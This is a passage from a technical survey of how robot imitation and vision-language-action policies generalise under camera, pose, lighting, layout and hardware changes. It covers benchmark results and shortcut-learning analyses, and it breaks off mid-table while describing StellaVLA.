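In 2020, researchers usually tested imitation policies in the same setting as the demonstrations. Toyer and colleagues built the MAGICAL benchmark to test them in settings that differ from the demonstrations. A small simulated robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace, in eight tasks such as gathering blocks of one colour or arranging blocks in a line. Every demonstration of a task starts from the same arrangement, and each policy learned from ten demonstrations. Most tests randomise one aspect of the scene at a time. Scores run from 0, for a robot that does nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstrator.

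| Method | Original scene | Positions shifted by up to 5% | New shapes | New colours | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

These are averages over tasks of very different difficulty, and a new layout brought the score close to zero in nearly every task. GAIL, which also trained by acting in the original scene, did better than cloning there but lost more when the colours changed. Some policies froze or moved in the wrong direction after the colour change, and randomly shifting the colours of the training images did little to prevent this.

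In one task, the robot has to find the block whose colour doesn't match its region and push it out. The policies drove the robot along a similar forward arc wherever it started. The demonstrations all used the same starting arrangement, so driving that arc fit them as well as pushing out the mismatched block did.

The camera view also mattered. By default, the image was centred on the robot and turned with it. Switching to a fixed view of the whole workspace lowered the score on new layouts from 0.14 to 0.04 for cloning and from 0.22 to 0.03 for GAIL. In a task where the robot must drive into a marked region, policies with the centred view tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is.

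Few imitation benchmarks followed this example. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) still criticised such benchmarks for often lacking enough variation between training and evaluation.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. The best VLAs succeed in well over 90% of its standard episodes. For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues varied 40 of its tasks in seven ways:

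- The external camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turns by 2° to 10°.
- The arm starts with different joint angles.
- A language model rewrites the instruction, for example by adding irrelevant detail or describing an object indirectly.
- The light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- Walls, floor or table get new textures.
- The images are blurred, foggy or distorted.
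- The layout changes, either through extra objects or because the target object has moved.

The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten model versions tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, an early open-source VLA. UniVLA is a VLA trained partly on video.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
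|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Averaged over all ten versions, moving the camera lowered success rates by 62 percentage points, and changing the starting pose lowered them by 60. The drop was 40 points for image noise, 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for new wording and 23 for new backgrounds. Some of the camera changes are drastic, so π0's 15.8% success rate doesn't show how often it would fail after a slight camera movement. The released benchmark also leaves out variations that all or most of the models tested on them had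 solved. This favours hard cases, but it changed the scores of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 by about five points at most.

Changes also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose one change preserves 60% of the original successes and another preserves 40%. If their effects simply multiplied, both together would preserve 24%. Fei and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using the covariance

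$$\Delta_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}(D_i,D_j\mid Y=1),$$

where $D_i$ is 1 if change $i$ is present and $Y=1$ marks a successful episode. With equal numbers of trials for each combination, the covariance is zero exactly when the effects multiply. It was consistently negative, so the policy did worse than the product. Tests that change one thing at a time therefore tend to overstate how well a policy will do in a kitchen where the camera, the light and the objects all differ.

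### Which inputs the models used

Several models lost only about ten points under new lighting. To find out why, Fei and colleagues blacked out the cameras. With every image black, success fell almost to zero, so the models were relying on the cameras rather than just replaying a motion. With only the external image black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. They got much of the information they needed from their wrist cameras, which see the object from close by.

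The results for the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the table support this. After the external camera was moved, the version with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. The wrist camera gave no similar benefit when the arm started in a new pose, which also changes the wrist camera's view.

Tests that changed the instructions suggested that a policy can appear robust because it ignores them. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on the Object suite, where each task is to pick up a named grocery item and put it in a basket. It did much worse only on the suite of long tasks. Fei and colleagues then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually still went for the original object.

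If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the policy can identify the task from the image alone. It then hardly uses the instruction, so new wording does little harm. This is the same weakness as with the shadow and the cup in the first section, except that here the task depends on the neglected input.

In the layout tests, adding extra objects barely affected π0 and four other models, but moving the target object lowered their success rates a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is.

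Newer models respond at least partly to wording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released systems on LIBERO-Para, which rephrases the instructions without changing their meaning. Average success fell from about 97% to 71%. A policy that ignored its instructions would have lost nothing, so these systems use the words but depend on familiar phrasing. Even so, a policy may not check whether its instructions fit the scene. When *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave a policy instructions that didn't fit, it kept manipulating the objects in front of it.

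### Scores in autumn 2026

Wang and colleagues also ran the six systems on LIBERO-Plus, three times each. Cosmos Policy and FastWAM are world-action models, which learn to predict video as well as actions, and the others are VLAs. The last column averages results across the six kinds of change shown and excludes changes in wording.

| System | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Average under change |
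|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 84.0 | 80.5 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 84.4 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 75.9 | 73.9 |
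| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The systems' scores differ by at most 1.58 points on the standard tasks, but their averages differ by up to 14.62 points when test conditions change. π0.5 has the lowest standard score but the highest average under changed conditions, 85.31%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has the highest standard score but the second-lowest average under changed conditions. Wang and colleagues regard only the results for π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM as fully faithful to the official test procedures, but the gaps among those three are similar, at 1.36 points on the standard tasks and 14.62 under changed conditions.

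Policies have improved considerably since 2025. On the same benchmark, π0 scored 13.8% with a moved camera and 6.0% with a new starting pose, while π0.5 scores 70.6% and 75.1%. Lighting changes now have little effect, with the six systems averaging 95.4%, but the averages for camera and starting pose are only 58.3% and 60.4%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus with wording changes included, 2.1 points above π0.5, but acknowledges that its method alone doesn't solve moved cameras or large rearrangements of the scene.

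*StarVLA-α* (2026) points out that the official procedure trains models only on standard LIBERO, so that the score measures transfer to unfamiliar conditions. Scores from models trained on similar variations are therefore not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues describe the "robot" column as a change in the robot's appearance or embodiment, but LIBERO-Plus changes only the initial joint angles. GR00T-N1.7's 38.4% therefore shows that it performs poorly from an unfamiliar starting pose, but does not measure how it would perform on a different robot.

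Moved objects are a greater problem than the layout column suggests. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that the performance of VLAs with over 90% success on standard LIBERO nearly collapsed when objects started in other positions or the task changed slightly. On one suite with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes, and OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found the same pattern. On the Object suite, π0.5 scored 99.0% with reworded instructions and 94.4% with altered objects, but 18.2% when objects had swapped places. For GR00T-N1.7, the figures were 97.6%, 86.0% and 0.0%. *RageVLA* (2026) likewise notes that current models' scores differ little with altered objects or new wording, but differ more with moved objects or changed tasks.

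Success rates can also miss cases where a change makes a robot perform worse but still finish the task. In a simulated example from *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 put a bowl on a plate as instructed after the camera angle had changed, but dropped it and picked it up again on the way. A real bowl might have broken. Higham and colleagues found other cases in which models had similar success rates under a change but moved very differently.

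### Changes to the robot's own hardware

A robot's setup changes over time as people bump cameras, calibrations go out of date and gripper pads wear down. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on eleven such changes, each at five levels of severity, while keeping the tasks and objects the same. For the eight models that ran on all four LIBERO suites, average success was 93.2% with the original setup, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. At the middle level, the external camera has moved 20° around the workspace and is up to 20% farther away or correspondingly closer.

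Cui and colleagues checked that the changed tasks were still possible. For the camera changes, they replayed human demonstrations to see whether the relevant objects were visible. In 5% of these episodes, an object the task required never came into view, which explains only a small part of the losses. On one suite, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23% after a large camera move, even though every required object came into view in every episode.

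Some of the changes don't alter the camera images directly. In one, the controller executes every command in a frame rotated about the vertical axis, as if the calibration between camera and arm were wrong. The first image of the episode is identical to the original, but an arm commanded to move straight ahead veers to one side. The task is still possible, since a replay that corrects for the rotation succeeds about as often as usual.

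The table shows success rates averaged over all five severity levels. OFT-Plus is the version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained further on varied scenes, and X-VLA is a VLA that outputs target poses for the gripper instead of small movements.

| Model | Original setup | External camera moved | Wrist camera displaced | Commands rotated | Robot base moved | Reported arm pose noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
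| π0.5 | 96.9 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 96.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 96.4 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 60.8 | 96.8 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 29.5 | 82.3 | 96.8 | 85.9 | 92.7 |

OFT-Plus, whose extra training had covered changes to the external camera, did better than OpenVLA-OFT only when that camera changed. Under all the other changes, including a displaced wrist camera, their scores were within two points of each other. A benchmark that changed only the external camera would have made OFT-Plus look generally robust.

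X-VLA shows nearly the opposite pattern, performing poorly when the camera is moved but almost as well as usual when commands are rotated. Cui and colleagues suggest that an arm given a target pose can keep correcting its remaining error, while errors in a series of small movements can add up. This explanation is plausible but untested, since X-VLA also differs from the other policies in its training data.

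Noise in the reported arm pose did almost no harm, but this doesn't show that the models are robust. Three of the nine models don't use the pose at all, and most of the others hardly use it, presumably because the camera images show the arm. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to the pose reported to OpenVLA-OFT, the model still succeeded in 96% of episodes on one suite. When they added the same noise to the controller's estimate of the pose, which makes the arm move wrongly, the success rate fell to 47%.

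Lowering the control rate from the usual 20 commands per second to 5 cut average success to 15%, because the arm overshot. At 20 commands per second, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, and policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At 5, it completes about 64%. Giving OpenVLA-OFT four times as long to finish helped little, but letting it observe the scene more often brought it back to 80% of its normal success rate.

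### How pooled recordings create shortcuts

The benchmarks so far show where policies fail but not why they came to depend on a particular camera or object position. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to how researchers assemble large data sets. Their main example is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. In a simulated scene, three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's recordings. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another laboratory's recordings.

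Xing and colleagues measured how varied each sub-dataset is and how far apart the sub-datasets lie. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of every episode into a feature vector of length 1. For a sub-dataset $D_i$, and for a collection of $m$ of them,

$$S_{\text{diversity}}^{D_i}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\big]},\qquad S_{\text{disparity}}=\frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,x'\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\big]}.$$

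Diversity is 1 if all the first images in a sub-dataset have the same features, and it grows as the features spread out. Disparity grows as images from different sub-datasets become less alike. The number $t$ sets how close two images have to be to count as similar. Across 27 sub-datasets, diversity was far below that of ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a robot dataset collected to be varied, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. The sub-datasets also formed clusters with little overlap.

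Suppose laboratory A films only cups, from the left, and laboratory B films only bowls, from the right. Neither laboratory's recordings contain a correlation between view and object, since neither varies in either respect. In the pooled data, the view predicts the object perfectly. Xing and colleagues express this with the normalised mutual information between a relevant factor $u$, such as the object, and a nuisance factor $v$, such as the view:

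$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

For two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of either factor, and within which the factors are independent,

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of both factors within each sub-dataset. With one view and one object per laboratory, $C=0$ and the measure is 1. If each laboratory had four equally common views and four equally common objects, $C$ would be 8 and the measure would fall to 1/3.

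Despite that fall, the unnormalised mutual information is still 1 bit, because each view can still be traced to one laboratory, and hence to the four objects it could contain. Variety within each laboratory means that the view no longer determines the action, so a policy has to use other inputs as well. The correlation between view and object disappears only if the laboratories share views or objects.

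Xing and colleagues give a bound for that case too, in which $C_{\text{overlap}}$ runs from 0, for no shared values, to 4, when both laboratories use all the same views and objects:

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-C_{\text{overlap}})}.$$

With complete overlap the bound is zero, but this is accurate only if the shared values are equally common in both laboratories. Suppose both laboratories film cups and bowls from the left and the right, but 90% of A's recordings show cups and 90% are from the left, while 90% of B's show bowls and 90% are from the right. The bound is then zero, although the true value is 0.32. Adding a few recordings from the other laboratory's viewpoint therefore weakens a shortcut but doesn't remove it.

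In controlled experiments on LIBERO, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera views and object positions. They tested the policies on positions from one sub-dataset seen from views in the other. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller gaps between them generally made policies rely less on the camera view. In some settings, this raised success from zero. Policies stopped relying on the view before they learned to do the task correctly. More object positions didn't help the one policy that received no instructions, perhaps because it had no other clue to which object mattered.

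Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm with π0. They used demonstrations with two objects, each with its own instruction and camera view. When they swapped the views, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task that the demonstrations had paired with that view. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both views, the success rate on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and π0 showed no sign of choosing the task by the camera view.

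Adding the third object helped, even though each original object still appeared in only one view. Before it was added, a policy could fit all the recordings by using the view and ignoring the instruction. Afterwards, each view came with two instructions, so the view alone could no longer determine the action. If the objects in each view are equally common, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4.

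More variety can also do harm. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, a small VLA's success rate on new combinations of task and view dropped to zero, because the model had learned to identify the task from the view. *The Moving Eye* (2026) also notes that adding viewpoints alone can induce shortcuts.

These experiments show that pooled data can cause shortcuts, but they do not show which shortcuts the large policies have learned. Xing and colleagues say they could not identify the specific correlations that policies learn from Open X-Embodiment.

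### Spurious features and missing skills

In the swapped-view tests, every view and every object had appeared in training, and only the combination was new. A policy that fails there by carrying out the task paired with that view in training has relied on a nuisance feature. Failures when LIBERO-Plus moves the camera are weaker evidence of such reliance, because standard LIBERO films its demonstrations from a fixed external camera, and a viewpoint that never varies can't correlate with the expert's actions. The policy learns from LIBERO how to map pixels to actions for one particular view, though it may still bring correlations between viewpoint and action from pretraining on pooled data.

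The extra training of OFT-Plus helps separate the possibilities. Fei and colleagues produced its data by replaying LIBERO's original action sequences in simulated scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures, image noise, wording and extra objects, and keeping the runs that succeeded. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The extra data included no new starting poses for the arm and no new positions for the target objects. Recordings of the same motions from more angles were therefore enough to fix most of the camera failures, although the training views differed from the test views by only about 5°. Fixing the pose failures probably requires motions that the recordings don't contain.

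An alternative explanation, from *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), is that a new camera viewpoint shifts the features a pretrained vision network produces, which disrupts the parts of the policy that use them. If so, realigning the features might restore the policy's performance without new demonstrations.

Observations of a real arm also suggest that much of the motor skill survives. *CoRe-VLA* (2026) moved the external camera by 0.4 to 1.6 metres, and only 10.0% to 13.3% of trials ended in local execution failures such as a poor grasp. In one task, the arm had to pick up whichever object was closest to a basket, but after the external camera moved, it took the cup that happened to be in its wrist camera's view. It could still grasp objects but no longer used the external camera's view to choose between them.

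When the target has moved or the arm starts from a new pose, one has to watch the arm to tell why it failed. If it goes to where the object used to be, it was relying on something other than the object's position. If it reaches for the object in the new place but fumbles the grasp, it has identified the right cause but lacks the skill. Benchmarks count both as failures. The arm that picked up soup when told to pick up tomato sauce also relied on the wrong cue, since it could clearly grasp an object but chose the wrong one. In *One View, One Action* (2026), π0.5 averaged 26.7% with new camera views and 30.0% with new starting poses over three tasks, but these similar scores may have quite different causes.

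*RageVLA* used a cleaner test, which works for policies that receive a list of detected objects and their positions. It left the scene and the images unchanged but gave each object in the list the position of the next one. The policy went to the false positions and failed, so it was using the list. If it had memorised its path, it would still have succeeded.

Changes to light and background are the closest to a pure test of nuisance features, because they don't change the correct path or where objects appear in the image. Most current systems handle changes in light and do fairly well with new backgrounds. A policy that fails under these changes has clearly responded to something irrelevant, but it may have failed because a new texture was unfamiliar, not because it had learned to associate that texture with an action. Rotated commands can't reveal a spurious visual feature, because the arm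 goes to the wrong place even if the image is right and the policy chooses correctly.

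## Training and run-time methods against distractors and visual shifts

Extra training on varied scenes fixed most of OpenVLA-OFT's failures with a moved camera, but few of its failures from a new starting pose. Most remedies likewise fix some kinds of failure and not others, because each changes only one part of the system. Engineers can change the demonstrations, the image features the policy extracts, the information it receives about the cameras and the task, or what happens while the robot is running.

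### Adding, varying and removing demonstrations

The easiest way to vary the data is to paste objects into the recorded images. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for ACT in two simulated tasks where an arm puts an object into a container, which stayed in one place in the first task and started in a random place in the second. Plain ACT, trained on 100 uncluttered demonstrations per task, succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of runs on a clean table. With competing objects and containers on the table, some matching the targets in colour or shape, it succeeded in 39.5% and 14.0%. Pasting competitors into the training images raised these figures to 100% and 64.0%, over 600 runs each.

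Pasting objects into training images only works if the recorded action is still right in the edited image. If a box is pasted between the gripper and the cup, the recorded action is wrong because the operator would have gone around the box. The designer also has to guess what kinds of objects will appear at test time.

More recordings of the same kind help less. In a real pick-and-place test in *PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), doubling the demonstrations raised success from 42% to 48%, a difference well within the margin of error for 50 trials. In the experiments of Xing and colleagues, showing a third object from both camera views helped, because the view then no longer determined the task.

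The opposite approach is to throw demonstrations away. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes CUPID, which uses influence functions to trace a policy's successes and failures back to individual demonstrations. Let $\ell_i$ be the training loss on demonstration $i$, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and $J$ the policy's expected return. By the standard influence-function argument, giving demonstration $i$ slightly more weight changes $J$ at the rate

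$$-\,\nabla J(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The factor $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which the network's weights would move, and its product with $\nabla J$ measures whether that move would help. One can estimate $\nabla J$ from test runs as the average of $R\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$, where $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the product is negative, the policy would probably do better without demonstration $i$.

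One of Agia's experiments applied CUPID to demonstrations with spurious correlations. Removing recordings can only break such a correlation if the data already contain exceptions. Suppose 80 of 100 recordings with a white background show one motion and 20 show another, while the recordings with a dark background are evenly split. Dropping 60 of the 80 makes the background uninformative. If all 100 showed the same motion, all 100 would have to be dropped. The test runs must also include some that call for the other motion in front of a white background. Otherwise the policy never fails because of the correlation, and CUPID has no failure to trace.

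### Features that relate to the action in the same way everywhere

Two methods from 2021 worked on the policy's features instead. OREO groups image features into object-like units and randomly hides whole units during training, so that the policy can't lean on a single object. It has no way of telling which objects matter, so it hides the cup as readily as the toy. Bica and colleagues used demonstrations from several environments and looked for features whose relation to the expert's action is the same in all of them. If $\Phi(O)$ stands for the features computed from the observation $O$, the condition is

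$$P_e(A \mid \Phi(O)) = P_{e'}(A \mid \Phi(O)) \quad \text{for all training environments } e, e'.$$

Suppose an operator records the cup task in two rooms. In both, the cup stands on the left half the time, and the operator always reaches for it. The shadow falls on the cup's side in 90% of the recordings in the first room and 60% in the second. The probability that the operator reaches left when the shadow is on the left is therefore 0.9 in the first room and 0.6 in the second, so the shadow fails the condition. The cup's position meets it, because in both rooms the operator always reaches left when the cup is on the left.

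The shadow also passes if it falls on the cup's side 90% of the time in both rooms, even if the rooms differ in other ways. A blank feature passes too, because the operator reaches left half of the time in both rooms. The method therefore still needs the ordinary prediction loss to make the features useful.

The invariance condition can even reject a real cause. Suppose the network identifies the cup's position correctly only 90% of the time, and the cup is on the left in 50% of the recordings in one room and 80% in the other. When the network outputs "left", the probability that the operator reached left is 0.90 in the first room and 0.97 in the second. These probabilities differ even though the operator responded only to the cup's position. Invariance is therefore most reliable when the features are accurate and the environments differ only in the correlation we want to remove.

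*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) creates such differences artificially. Its method, DILL, alters the viewpoint, surroundings, camera characteristics or image quality in clips from about 158,000 robot trajectories. It uses these clips to train two encoders, which the finished robot does not run. The task encoder learns to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same clip, and the domain encoder learns to produce similar features for different clips altered in the same way. A further loss discourages correlation between the two sets of features. The policy then learns to predict the task features of the next few frames as well as its actions, while another loss discourages correlation between its features of the current image and the domain features.

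The alterations change the image but not the recorded motion, so they are interventions on the image. They break any correlation between an altered factor and the action, but leave correlations with unaltered factors in place. Kim and colleagues give object layouts, initial states and language templates as examples of unaltered factors.

DILL was first evaluated on the simulated swapped-view test of Xing and colleagues. Its base policy never completed the instructed task and mostly did the one paired with that view in training. A version that predicted future features without separating task from domain also never succeeded. DILL succeeded in 58% of trials and almost never did the wrong task. Predicting future features therefore helped only when those features left out the view.

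On the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, with only the external camera as input, the success rates were:

| Policy | Original | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Average under change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Base policy with DILL's altered data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

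The second row shows that the altered images alone don't explain the result. But DILL performs well below OpenVLA-OFT in the original scene and with new backgrounds, so OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice when the camera is fixed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong invariance may remove useful information. DILL used none of the LIBERO-Plus images in training, but its alterations covered the same kinds of change.

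The real-robot test of DILL covers both visual changes used in training and new ones. Under the changes used in training, the base policy fell from 84.1% to 48.3%, and DILL from 88.9% to 83.8%. Under cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, which the encoders had not been trained on, the base policy scored 64.0% and DILL 82.0%. DILL's advantage over the base policy was about half as large under the new changes (18 points against 35.5), but those changes also lowered the base policy's score less.

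### PerturBot: making shortcuts insufficient

PerturBot, a method from Liu and colleagues, also edits the training data, but it targets three specific shortcuts in π0.5. An object close to the wrist camera can draw the arm away from the object the instruction names. A familiar noun can trigger the action paired with it in training, so that "push the bowl" produces a grasp. The arm may also lift after the gripper closes on nothing, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows a grasp.

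Let $d$ be the decision the policy must make, $s$ the shortcut and $e$ the evidence it should use. The recordings give the policy no reason to use the evidence when

$$I(d;e\mid s)=0,$$

meaning that the evidence adds no information about the decision once the shortcut is known. This can happen because shortcut and evidence always agree, as with the object in front of the wrist camera. An edit to the image can break that agreement. It can also happen because the decision never varies, as with the lift, and then only new recordings help. No editing can create a recording of the arm reopening its gripper after a failed grasp.

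PerturBot therefore inserts decoy objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp. It also adds detailed captions of what the arm is doing and mixes in random and failed motions, labeled with what actually happened. Liu and colleagues tested every combination on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container. They ran each policy once on the same 50 layouts, and used two further sets of 50 trials to check for distraction and for lifting after an empty grasp. The table gives percentages with 95% margins.

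| Training | Success | Distracted by object near wrist camera | Lifted after empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42 ± 14 | 68 ± 13 | 82 ± 11 |
| Decoys | 52 ± 14 | 36 ± 13 | 80 ± 11 |
| Captions | 54 ± 14 | 62 ± 14 | 78 ± 11 |
| Random and failed motions | 56 ± 14 | 64 ± 13 | 44 ± 14 |
| Decoys and captions | 64 ± 13 | 30 ± 13 | 76 ± 12 |
| Decoys and motions | 66 ± 13 | 34 ± 13 | 40 ± 14 |
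| Captions and motions | 68 ± 13 | 58 ± 14 | 38 ± 14 |
| All three | 84 ± 10 | 20 ± 11 | 24 ± 12 |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48 ± 14 | 66 ± 13 | 80 ± 11 |
| No wrist camera | 26 ± 12 | 12 ± 9 | 88 ± 9 |

The gap between 42% and 84% is far too large to be chance. The gains from single components could be chance, judging by the margins of error alone, and the full method's margin overlaps with that of the best pair. Liu and colleagues also report success in blocks of ten layouts, but the margins there are 15 to 30 points, too wide to compare most of the policies. Since all policies faced the same layouts, comparing them layout by layout might be more conclusive. The two probes gave clearer results. Decoys roughly halved distraction and the added motions roughly halved the empty lifts, but neither had much effect on the other failure.

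Decoy placement may also matter. When Liu and colleagues placed decoys anywhere in the image, including in the path of the grasp, success was 40%, compared with 52% when they kept decoys off the path. The difference is consistent with the argument about invalid recordings, but it is within the noise.

The policy without a wrist camera was distracted least and succeeded least. A test that only adds distractors would reward it for missing information that it needs. Liu and colleagues therefore propose an offline score that uses two kinds of edit. Let $R$ be how much the predicted action changes, relative to its normal size, when the edit should make no difference. Let $S$ be the fraction of the required change that the policy makes when the edit should make a difference. After limiting both to between 0 and 1, the score is

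$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores an input has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding the targeted failures, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate. The score needs no robot runs, which makes it a more useful offline measure than held-out error for this purpose, but someone must record the expert's action under each edited condition.

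The real-robot probes closely match the training because both use decoys near the wrist camera and empty grasps. The simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 tested policies trained only on clean scenes against broader, random changes in textures, lighting, clutter, table height and instruction wording. PerturBot succeeded in 58.2% of those episodes, and in 49.8% when trained without the decoys.

### Giving the policy the camera geometry

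A moved camera needs a different remedy because the policy still has to use the image. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes the position and direction of every camera as input and computes, for each image patch, the lines in space along which the camera sees it. A scene encoder turns the images and lines from any number of cameras into a fixed number of features. It learns to do this by predicting what each available camera sees, including cameras left out of its input. The wrist cameras move with the arm, so they already provide many viewpoints. After this training, the encoder stays fixed, and π0.5 receives its features along with the usual images.

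Han and colleagues compared this with plain π0.5 on 16 simulated two-armed tasks, giving both methods four camera views. The table groups success rates by how far the cameras had moved around the workspace.

| Policy | Training views | Moved 0–30° | Moved 30–60° | Moved 60–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.9 | 43.4 | 34.1 | 30.1 |
| VersaCamVLA | 53.4 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.4 |

In the main test, which covered the whole range, π0.5 lost 16.00 percentage points and VersaCamVLA lost 0.81. Each average comes from 1,600 runs, 100 per task. Chance could produce a difference of about three points, so VersaCamVLA's average loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Its results on individual tasks changed by −13 to +8 points. On a real robot, with 20 runs on each of three tasks, π0.5 fell from 41.7% to 13.3%, while VersaCamVLA rose from 53.3% to 58.3%.

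Part of the advantage may come from the data. The scene encoder trained on images from six fixed and two wrist cameras in simulation, more than π0.5 received. The method also needs calibrated cameras, but in a test with three views, adding typical calibration errors of 5 cm and 5° along each axis lowered success only from 52.6% to 50.4%. The method offers little protection against changes in appearance. In scenes with randomised textures, lighting and clutter, it scored 23.0%, compared with 21.6% for π0.5.

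*One View, One Action* changes the action labels instead. A movement to the robot's left is a movement to the left for a camera behind the robot, but a movement away from the lens for a camera on its right. If $\Delta p^{b}$ is the recorded movement in the robot's own coordinates and $R_c$ the rotation from those coordinates to camera $c$, the label for that camera is

$$\Delta p^{c} = R_c\,\Delta p^{b}.$$

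A separate part of the network learns to predict this label from each camera's image, while the main part still predicts the movement the robot carries out. Across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, success rose from 77.4% for π0.5 to 88.1%. It rose from 66.2% to 75.4% with moved cameras and from 67.2% to 88.4% with new starting poses. Dropping the camera-specific parts at run time saves computation and gives an overall success rate of 85.7%. This smaller version succeeded in 35 of 60 real-world trials with moved cameras or new starting poses, compared with 17 for π0.5.

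*One View, One Action* improves performance from new starting poses by adding only new labels to old motions. Some failures from new poses must therefore come from how policies relate what they see to how they should move. This is surprising because OFT-Plus, trained on new images of old motions, had hardly improved with new poses, which suggested that policies needed new motions.

### Showing a demonstration at test time

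Another approach leaves the training scenes as they are and gives the policy an example of the task when it starts. *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts a stored demonstration into a plan, a list of subgoals with key images, and written descriptions of the arm's movements. The policy receives these along with the current images. On LIBERO-Plus, under the benchmark's official protocol, it succeeded in 85.1% of episodes, compared with 75.0% for a control with the same network and training data but no demonstration.

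| Kind of change | Control | StellaVLA |
|---|---|---|
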